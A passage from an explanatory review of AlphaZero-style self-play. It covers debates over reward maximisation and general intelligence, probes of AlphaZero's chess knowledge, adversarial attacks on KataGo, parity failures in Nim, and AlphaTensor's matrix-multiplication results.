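The results depend partly on the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When OpenAI's own system also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, the best score was 99.9 per cent. In that setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It worked out how each game behaved, wrote the rules in shorthand and used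 them to plan.

GPT-6 can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience, an ability that AlphaZero's matches never tested. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI. The games have fixed rules, no randomness and definite goals, so they are much simpler than the real world.

The benchmark counts actions within a game but not what a model learned beforehand, and large AI models start with an enormous amount of training. In 2019, Chollet wanted to exclude systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumed, because they could not be fairly compared with people. His original formula would lower a large model's score to account for any relevant knowledge it had before playing the games.

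*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contains another objection, that the ARC approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It applies Marcus's point about AlphaZero to a different set of games, and only tests on other tasks can settle the question.

### The argument that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest theoretical case for AlphaZero's approach. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve a single purpose, maximising reward. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, wrote the paper with three other reinforcement learning researchers, including Richard Sutton.

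They gave the example of a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It doesn't need a separate goal for perception, memory or social intelligence. Similarly, a robot that maximises the cleanliness of a kitchen might need language to predict a mess from a conversation, and social skills to persuade children to make less mess.

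The argument has three premises: rich environments are so complex that an agent needs many abilities to obtain much reward, an agent that succeeds in one must therefore have those abilities, and trial and error can produce such an agent. If all three are true, a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent in a rich environment could be a route to AGI.

AlphaZero was the paper's main example of a working system. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, tactics, shapes and endgames, often using a different method for each, and had difficulty combining the parts. AlphaZero's only goal was to win. It found new openings, learned to balance influence against territory, and played safely when it was ahead. When DeepMind used the same method for chess, it learned other things, such as how to value the mobility of its pieces. Silver and colleagues inferred that reward had been enough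 to produce these abilities in a simple environment, and argued that richer environments could produce more, perhaps eventually all of them.

AlphaZero is good evidence for the first part of this inference, because one very simple reward led to a wide range of Go skills that nobody had specified. The step to richer environments is much less certain. Silver and colleagues listed many ways in which environments differ, and AlphaZero's games are easy in most of these respects. The moves are discrete, nothing is hidden or random, and each game ends before a new one starts afresh. A squirrel has none of these advantages and may die from its first serious mistake.

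AlphaZero also did not get all its abilities from reward. Planning is one of the abilities that the paper's hypothesis is meant to explain, but DeepMind's programmers wrote AlphaZero's search. AlphaZero is therefore not an example of planning arising from reward. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which allows agents to have built-in abilities and leaves open how to construct them.

### Critics of the reward hypothesis

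One objection is that the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticised the paper for repeating its claim instead of offering specific evidence. With enough ingenuity, one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some reward. Silver and colleagues had accepted this and said they were making a stronger claim, that many different simple rewards would lead to the same broad abilities. Researchers could test that claim by training agents in rich environments, but AlphaZero's results do not test it.

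Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to representing all goals by a single number. They accepted that a highly constrained task such as Go may have one clear objective, but argued that most decisions outside games involve several conflicting ones. For example, an animal must manage hunger, thirst, pain and reproduction, and a kitchen robot must consider health as well as cleanliness.

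Silver and colleagues had suggested that a single reward could be a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a robot must choose between three plans, with scores for cleanliness and safety:

| Plan | Cleanliness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Most people would choose C. But if cleanliness has a weight of w and safety 1 − w, plans A, B and C score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights favours C. Rewarding each plan by the lower of its cleanliness and safety scores would make C the best plan. The example is therefore an argument against weighted sums, not against all single-number rewards. Vamplew and colleagues also pointed out that no single number can represent some preferences, such as giving one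 objective absolute priority and using another only to break ties.

Their point about new tasks applies more directly to AlphaZero. An agent that has seen only one reward has little basis for adapting when the goal changes, while an agent that keeps track of several objectives can switch between them quickly. AlphaZero's value output estimates only who will win, not by how much, so it would need more training to win at Go by as many points as possible.

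A related debate is about which goals a reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguished Sutton's older reward hypothesis, that maximising reward can express every goal, from the 2021 hypothesis that pursuing reward leads to intelligent abilities. Someone could accept Sutton's hypothesis and reject the 2021 one.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's most recent experience. For example, an agent might have to pass through two rooms and turn the same way in both. If turning left twice and turning right twice both earn the maximum, then left and right must be equally good in each room, so turning left and then right also earns the maximum. A reward that also depended on the first turn would solve the problem. The limitation does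 not affect chess, where the result is easy to express as a reward, but it shows that choosing a reward can be a problem in itself.

*Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes that reward maximisation has proved powerful only in a limited class of applications and is insufficient as a framework for studying intelligence. The first conclusion does not establish the second, because the method's limits so far do not show what it could do in a richer environment. AlphaZero's success does not show that a richer environment would be enough, either.

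### LeCun and Hassabis on whether intelligence can be general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" compared with computers because we lack the memory to search through enough continuations.

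LeCun had made the same complaint before, in a talk described by Columbia Engineering. He said he hated the term AGI, and that we can only imagine the problems we are able to imagine. He preferred "advanced machine intelligence", a term Meta had adopted.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that the human brain is extremely general because its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared the brain to a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

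LeCun's chess example does not refute Hassabis, because a system can learn a very wide range of things without being the best at each of them. However, the Turing machine comparison sets a weak standard, since it assumes the learner has as much time, memory and data as it needs. In practice these are always limited, and Chollet's work suggests that needing less of them is a large part of being intelligent.

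AlphaZero would not meet even this weak standard. Its chess network accepts only encoded chess positions, so extra time and data would not let it learn a language.

The two men agreed more about current AI systems than the exchange suggested. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that both thought the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

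### The proposal to replace AGI

In February 2026, LeCun and three other researchers set out his position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argued that a useful definition of the field's goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that existing definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. They judged Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They called Hassabis's definition, a system that can do almost any cognitive task people can, inconsistent because human abilities are not truly general.

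They answered his Turing machine argument by saying that even if the brain approximates a Turing machine, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. By their standard, even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people.

In place of AGI they proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and also learn useful tasks they cannot. They expected such systems to consist of specialised parts, and said that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns.

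Goldfeder and colleagues cited AlphaZero as an example of a supposedly general method that succeeds by exploiting the strong structure of one family of tasks. They also praised self-play because it can take a system beyond human ability without imitating people. AlphaZero fits the superhuman part of their definition well, but whether it fits the adaptable part depends on how one measures speed. It learns extremely fast in clock time but needs far more games than a person does. The paper refers to speed and efficiency under realistic resource limits but does not specify which resources count.

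Much of the dispute with Hassabis is about what "general" means. When most researchers call a system general, they mean that it has roughly the breadth of human ability, not that it can solve every conceivable problem. The new definition from Goldfeder and colleagues leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

Their claim that specialised systems will win has more practical importance. They argued that spending resources on unrelated tasks leaves fewer for the main one, and that training on several tasks can make a system worse at each. They also acknowledged that training on tasks with a common structure can improve performance across them. Which effect is larger depends on the case. AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict protein structures, supports their claim. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against a general rule, because the highest-scoring models were general-purpose.

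If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a laboratory could carry out much of the second step of DeepMind's plan without building AGI, by using specialised systems, some trained by methods like AlphaZero's.

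## What the trained programs know and where they fail

A program can play very well because it has learned the principles of a game, or because it has learned a huge number of patterns that usually work. Researchers can't tell which from match results, so they have looked for familiar ideas inside AlphaZero's chess network and tested programs on positions where the right move is known mathematically. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so most of these tests used similar programs, mainly Leela Chess Zero and KataGo.

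### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that AlphaZero's network has a good deal in common with human chess thinking, although it learned without human games. The team came from DeepMind and Google Brain and included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones score king safety or piece mobility. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and wrote 116 more.

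For any position, each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. The researchers tried to predict each concept from the activations of each layer with a simple formula, known as a linear probe:

predicted concept = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The fitting procedure pushed most of the weights to zero. A probe this simple cannot calculate much by itself, so a good prediction means the network has already computed most of the information the prediction requires. The positions came from 100,000 human games, and the researchers tested each probe on positions they had not used to fit it.

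AlphaZero trained for a million steps in this study. After 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The probes began to predict many concepts more accurately at about 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. Early in training, the material on the board best predicted the network's value output, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

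The probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, so the network seems to compute at least one move ahead before the tree search begins.

Some concepts were hard or impossible to predict, especially those about pawns. A successful probe does not prove that the network uses a concept, because the activations may contain something else that usually occurs with it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged this and described their evidence as correlational.

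Some human concepts may be only intermediate steps in the network's calculation. Probes for threats and material worked much better in the trained network's early layers than in its later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the chess transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues, which plays without search and did not learn by self-play. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

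### New concepts taught to grandmasters

If AlphaZero's network contains human ideas, it may also contain ideas that people have not had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The study defined a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations. To find candidates, the researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and calculated a direction that separated them. They kept only candidates that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if training a weaker version of the network on example positions made it choose AlphaZero's moves more often in other examples of the concept. It was new if patterns drawn from AlphaZero's own games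 described it better than patterns drawn from human games.

The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in total. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their scores:

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
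| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but if each stage used a third of the puzzles, they got only five, three, two and one more right. The study also had no comparison group to show how much they would have improved from practice alone. Schut and colleagues called the study preliminary and its result a proof of concept. It is still relevant to the second step of DeepMind's plan, because leading experts apparently learned from a program that had taught itself.

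### An opponent that beats KataGo

These studies show that a self-taught network can contain sophisticated ideas, but not that it understands every important part of the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a large gap in the knowledge of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They found it by training an adversarial policy, a player that learns to exploit one particular opponent.

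The researchers used a method much like AlphaZero's, but trained the adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its internal values. The adversary began by playing randomly against an early version of KataGo, and the researchers matched it with stronger versions as it improved.

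The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary.

The second adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary let KataGo form a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo could easily have defended the ring but did not try until it was too late.

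This cyclic attack won all 1,048 test games when KataGo played without search. KataGo normally examines many positions before each move, a search measured in visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays far above the level of the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, but at that setting it still lost 1,007 of 1,052 games to the attack. Against a version without the passing defence, the attack won 72 per cent of games even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

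Amateurs beat the adversary, so it defeats KataGo by exploiting a specific error rather than by playing better Go. It also beat other strong Go programs that it had not been trained against, and human experts learned to use the attack without a computer.

AlphaZero's method has shown a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a private replica of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90 per cent of Go games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 simulations per move, the number used in AlphaZero's training.

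In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real programs train on a limited number of games, with the same network playing both sides. If that network misjudges rings, neither side is likely to attack one, so the training games may never reveal the mistake.

### Three attempts to repair the weakness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Some protected KataGo against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

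KataGo's developer had already started the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, began from positions with cyclic groups. KataGo became very good at beating the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new ones. One exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. Others used new versions of the cyclic attack. After the developer added examples of both kinds of attack to KataGo's training, another adversary won with a larger ring.

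For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. It still often lost to the last adversary in the series and to a new one trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Cyclic attacks beat the transformer too, so the convolutional network's focus on local patterns is probably not why KataGo misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may explore too little.

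| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defences | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, after training on cyclic positions | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
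| After nine rounds against adversaries | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |

Even the lowest search level in the table is well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman. The rows are hard to rank because they differ in search budget and amount of adversary training. Still, the defences seem to have helped, since adversaries won less often against KataGo's best-defended versions at high search levels. The newest KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so later versions may be more resistant.

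The failure of the defences is more informative than the original weakness. The new rings differed from the old in size, location and the shape of the stones inside, but people find all of them about equally easy to handle. KataGo had trained on many examples of rings deciding the game, but what it learned did not carry over reliably to slightly different rings.

### Endgames with known answers

Adversaries search for a program's worst mistakes, so they do not show how common mistakes are. Chess endgames can show this, because computers have calculated perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in tables. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with these tables for every non-trivial endgame with three or four pieces, including the kings. It counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw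 or loss, or a draw into a loss.

They tested a weak network from early in Leela's training and a strong one from 2021. Across the 20.6 million positions with four pieces, the totals were:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 |

The strong network chose a wrong move in about one position in 430 without search, and one in 29,000 with it. With search, it made no mistakes in three-piece endings. This is very good play by human standards, but these are among the simplest positions in chess, and an endgame table lists the correct result for every one of them.

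Search usually helped, but not always immediately. In one position, the network and the search both initially selected a king move that led to a draw, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. In another, the network's first choice was correct, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a drawing move because the value estimates were wrong. Haque and colleagues concluded that search corrects a bad first choice when the network's value estimates are accurate.

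Search helped less in Go. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by the same group (Haque, Husna and colleagues), describes a test of KataGo on late Go positions made up of areas that do not affect one another. Mathematicians can calculate the value of each area and the best order in which to play them. In 120 positions where White could win by half a point, an exact solver playing White won every game. KataGo, playing White with a small search, won 109 and lost 11.

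Increasing KataGo's search from 100 to more than 100,000 positions gave small and inconsistent improvements. In one case, KataGo examined 200,000 positions without finding the only winning move. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, when the correct figure was 100.

### The parity rule in Nim

The mathematics of these Go endgames also applies to Nim, a much simpler game. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A short calculation called the nim-sum identifies the winning moves in any position.

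To find the nim-sum, write the size of each heap in binary, where the columns stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, and count the 1s in each column. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The nim-sum has a 1 for each odd count and a 0 for each even count, so here it is 1011. A player who faces a nim-sum of zero will lose against perfect play. In any other position, the player to move can win by making every count even. Here the player must change the 8, 2 and 1 columns, which turns the heap of 9 (1001) into a heap of 2 (0010), so the only winning move is to take seven objects from the heap of 9.

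The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap, and so at least one column. If all the counts are even, any move makes at least one odd, and the other player can always make them all even again. The empty board has only even counts, so the player who keeps making them all even takes the last object.

Neural networks find it unusually difficult to learn parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Someone who sees most of a chess or Go board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is winning, but in Nim, one hidden heap can make the rest of the board useless as a guide. Positions that look very different can also have the same nim-sum, as explained in *NIM*, an online demonstration from Queen Mary University of London.

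Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, a paper later accepted by the journal *Machine Learning*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. Nim is an impartial game, which means that both players have the same moves available in any position. The boards started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, and the researchers then added heaps of 11 and 13:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | The policy network's choice of move |
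|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | Much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | Less of an advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing | Almost random |

The drop is striking because all these boards are tiny for a computer. An ordinary program could calculate the result of every seven-heap position and store it in a table.

Search did not always correct the networks' errors. In the five-heap position in the worked example, the policy network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight objects from the heap of 9, which is a losing move. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times. In a six-heap position, the search found the winning move after 65,536 simulations, although the network had given losing moves higher probabilities. From the seven-heap starting position, which has three winning moves,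 it found none in four million simulations, even though that is more than six times the number of possible positions.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis used these results to distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent when the game starts from its normal position. An expert plays the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion need not be an expert, because it may be able to steer each game towards positions it handles well.

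They illustrated the difference between a champion and an expert with a Nim board of one heap of two objects and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both objects from the larger heap, because every later move removes a whole heap and the result cannot change. A program could become a champion on this board by memorising that one move. To be an expert, it must also handle positions where some of the single objects are gone but the heap of two remains. It should take one object from that heap if the number of singles is odd and both if it is even, so it has to learn parity.

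The five-heap program was closer to a champion than to an expert. It played the right first move with 97.9 per cent confidence but failed badly in some later positions. Its rating against its own earlier versions rose throughout training, so it would have looked successful to anyone who didn't know the correct moves.

Two further experiments tested whether parity was the problem. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the neural networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. On the five-heap board, the tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy, and the policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network. The tables and networks estimated values about equally well, so the networks' disadvantage on this small board was mainly in choosing moves.

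In the second experiment, each player had separate heaps. The best strategy is then to take one object at a time, which needs no parity calculation, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the training system worked and represented the board adequately. It is weaker evidence about parity, because the new game was simpler in every respect.

The experiments used a small network and 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, far less than DeepMind used for AlphaZero. Zhou and Riis accepted that other network designs or newer versions of the algorithm might do better, and they did not claim to have proved the task impossible. With enough training, a larger network could probably memorise all 645,120 positions of the seven-heap board, but that would not show that it had learned the rule, which works for any number of heaps.

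Similar problems occur in chess, though less often. Zhou and Riis built a pawn ending that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4 per cent, but the search corrected this after examining a few positions. In a position from a real game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million positions.

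### A remedy for Nim

In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) later made the rule much easier to learn by giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. A player who has just made the nim-sum zero can answer the opponent's next move without recalculating the sum. The player only has to see which binary digits the opponent changed and change the same digits back to an even count, usually in another heap.

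Suppose a player takes seven objects in the example above, leaving heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2. The opponent reduces one heap of 5 to 4, which changes only the last binary digit. The player can reply by removing the heap of 1, which changes the last digit again and restores the nim-sum to zero. Until choosing a reply, the player has to compare only the changed heap's old and new sizes.

Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 objects and a million training examples. A network given only the current position chose a winning move about 8 per cent of the time, close to chance. The network given both positions stayed near 54 per cent for a while and then reached almost 100. With 200 simulations per move, players using the two-position networks won 79.5 per cent of games against players using the single-position networks.

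The test was easier than self-play because Riis gave the networks the correct moves as training targets, and because every example followed a position with a nim-sum of zero, where the shortcut applies. Learning from wins and losses alone remained difficult. The remedy also came from a person who knew the mathematics of Nim, which supports Marcus's view that the choice of representation can matter a great deal. However, DeepMind already gave AlphaZero several earlier positions in chess and Go, so the remedy is not an unusual addition to the method.

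Riis also proved that a network given only the current position cannot play perfectly on Nim boards of every size if it has a fixed number of layers, fixed numerical precision and a size that grows only moderately with the board. Adding a search of moderate length does not remove this limit. The theorem concerns boards that grow without bound, so it does not by itself explain why Zhou and Riis's program failed with seven heaps.

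### Other board sizes and rule variants

Someone who understands a game's principles should be able to adapt when its rules change slightly. The evidence on whether trained programs can do this is limited, partly because developers usually retrain them for each new version. McGrath and colleagues mention that DeepMind used AlphaZero to explore chess variants proposed by Kramnik. DeepMind trained it from scratch for each set of rules, so the work again shows that the method is flexible but does not test whether a trained program can adapt to new rules.

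Haque, Husna and colleagues note in their talk that KataGo has a single network that can play on several board sizes and under different rules. Its developer trained it on these variations, so its flexibility is evidence that one network can learn a family of related games, but weaker evidence that a network trained on one version can adapt to another.

Testing with Chess960 (Fischer Random chess) comes closer to measuring transfer, because little changes except the starting position. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, the transformer has a rating of 2,750 at standard chess but plays Chess960 closer to an amateur level. Much of its skill must therefore depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

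Leela is near the top of the rating list for the same variant, so a neural network can still play well when the starting position changes. Leela uses search and was trained differently, and the ratings do not show which difference matters more.

### How much the failures matter

These programs' failures on composed puzzles can fairly be defended on the grounds that such positions rarely occur in normal play, and KataGo remains far stronger than any person in ordinary games. That defence is less convincing for the cyclic attack, which begins from an empty board and uses only legal moves. The KataGo versions that lost to it are not even champions by Zhou and Riis's definition. Rare situations can also matter more outside games, where a system may face opponents who look for its weaknesses or conditions its designers did not foresee.

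Another defence is that the network is only half of the program, and search can correct its mistakes. Search removed over 98 per cent of the strong Leela network's mistakes in four-piece endings and reduced the adversaries' success in Go. But the network also guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches. When both of its outputs are wrong, more simulations may only repeat the error, as in the seven-heap Nim position. An exhaustive search would solve that position easily, so the weakness comes from combining search with a poor guide rather than from search in general.

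People have blind spots too. Before they studied AlphaZero's solutions, the four grandmasters solved at most 38 per cent of the puzzles based on its concepts, and most people who play Nim never discover the nim-sum on their own. People and programs differ more clearly in how they learn after someone points out a mistake. A person can learn the nim-sum from a short explanation and apply it to any number of heaps, and a beginner at Go can learn to watch for rings. KataGo trained on many examples of rings and still lost to variations. AlphaZero-style programs cannot receive an explanation, a disadvantage that has little to do with how well they learn from games.

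The Go and Nim results are strong evidence that a program can be superhuman on average, or keep improving against its own earlier versions, while missing a principle that people find simple. In a statement from Queen Mary University of London, Riis said that impressive performance is "not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". According to the same statement, the findings do not diminish what self-play achieved in chess and Go.

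Zhou and Riis also connected their results to DeepMind's ambition to solve intelligence, arguing that AlphaZero's method is poorly suited to abstract reasoning. This conclusion is reasonable for the method in its original form, but it does not extend to all learning systems, since Riis's own network learned to restore the nim-sum once it had suitable input and training.

Zhou and Riis also suggested letting a program take actions outside the game, as a person might scribble on paper while working out a rule. GPT-6 did something similar when it wrote down the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its success shows that a trained system can find and use explicit rules in an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 learned in a very different way from AlphaZero, however, so this does not show that self-play alone would have produced the same ability.

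## What the method achieved outside games

The second step of DeepMind's plan depends on solving problems that nobody designed as games. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), published two months after the AlphaZero preprint, collected researchers' doubts about how far the method could extend beyond board games. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing".

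The doubts concerned three conditions that chess and Go meet and most problems do not. One is full information. Noam Brown, then working on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, said that most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information.

Another condition is a clear objective function. AlphaZero only had to win, whereas a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger, obey the law and weigh risks to human life. Domingos gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. Tay learned that racist insults did this best, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

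The last condition is an exact simulator. Chelsea Finn, who was training robot arms at Berkeley, said that all the successes came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulated physics leaves out much of what happens when a robot touches something, so a robot learning to screw on a bottle cap has to practice with real bottles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, added that a learned model is very different from a perfect one when reality is complex.

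Board games also provide an opponent. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI pointed out that in self-play the opponent is always equally strong, and whatever the program learns, the opponent immediately uses against it. Most problems in science and engineering have no opponent, so researchers had to find a substitute.

Hidden information has proved the least serious obstacle, at least in games. Brown's program Libratus had already beaten four poker professionals by $1.7 million over 20 days in January 2017. StarCraft II was still beyond AI when Quanta's article appeared, but DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in 2019, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. But neither program used AlphaZero's algorithm, and AlphaStar began by imitating human players.

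When DeepMind applied AlphaZero's method outside games, it mostly chose useful problems that already met the three conditions and described them as games.

### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they run neural networks. The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Computers can also use his method on large matrices by dividing each one into a 2×2 grid of blocks and treating the blocks like single numbers. Multiplying two blocks takes many steps, so doing it seven times instead of eight saves a great deal of work.

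Complex numbers offer a simpler example of how to save a multiplication. The product (a + bi)(c + di) has a real part, ac − bd, and an imaginary part, ad + bc, which seem to require four multiplications. Three are enough:

| Move | Product | Use | Real part still missing | Imaginary part still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | ac − bd | ad + bc |
| 1 | (a + b)(c + d) | Add to the imaginary part | ac − bd | −ac − bd |
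| 2 | ac | Add to the real part, subtract from the imaginary | −bd | −bd |
| 3 | bd | Subtract from both | 0 | 0 |

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a one-player game. Its program, AlphaTensor, starts with a three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor, that records everything still missing from the answer. On each move, AlphaTensor chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the tensor. The game ends when every number in the tensor is zero, which guarantees that the method is correct. AlphaTensor loses one point per move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best.

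This game has full information, an exact score and a simulator that consists of simple arithmetic. AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's network-guided search and its way of learning from finished games, but DeepMind's researchers had to add a good deal:

- The game usually has more than a trillion possible moves, compared with hundreds in Go. The search therefore considers only a sample of moves that the network proposes.
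- They designed a new network around the structure of tensors.
- They made five million practice puzzles by working backwards, choosing random moves and adding up the tensor that those moves would solve. The network learned to recover the moves.
- They rewrote each problem in about 100,000 mathematically equivalent forms. A solution to any of them solves the original.

The last two additions gave AlphaTensor the varied practice that an opponent provides in chess. Fawzi and colleagues reported that the additions made AlphaTensor substantially better than a plain AlphaZero agent. Google DeepMind (2022) acknowledged that the domain differs significantly from traditional games. This supports Marcus's expectation that different problems would need different built-in machinery. However, AlphaTensor did not learn from any human-devised matrix methods.

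Its best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in 50 years. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Applied five times, it would multiply 1,024×1,024 matrices with about 19 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. The researchers combined the algorithms it found to improve the record for more than 70 larger sizes. For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found over 14,000 distinct algorithms that use 49 multiplications, matching the record, but none that use fewer.

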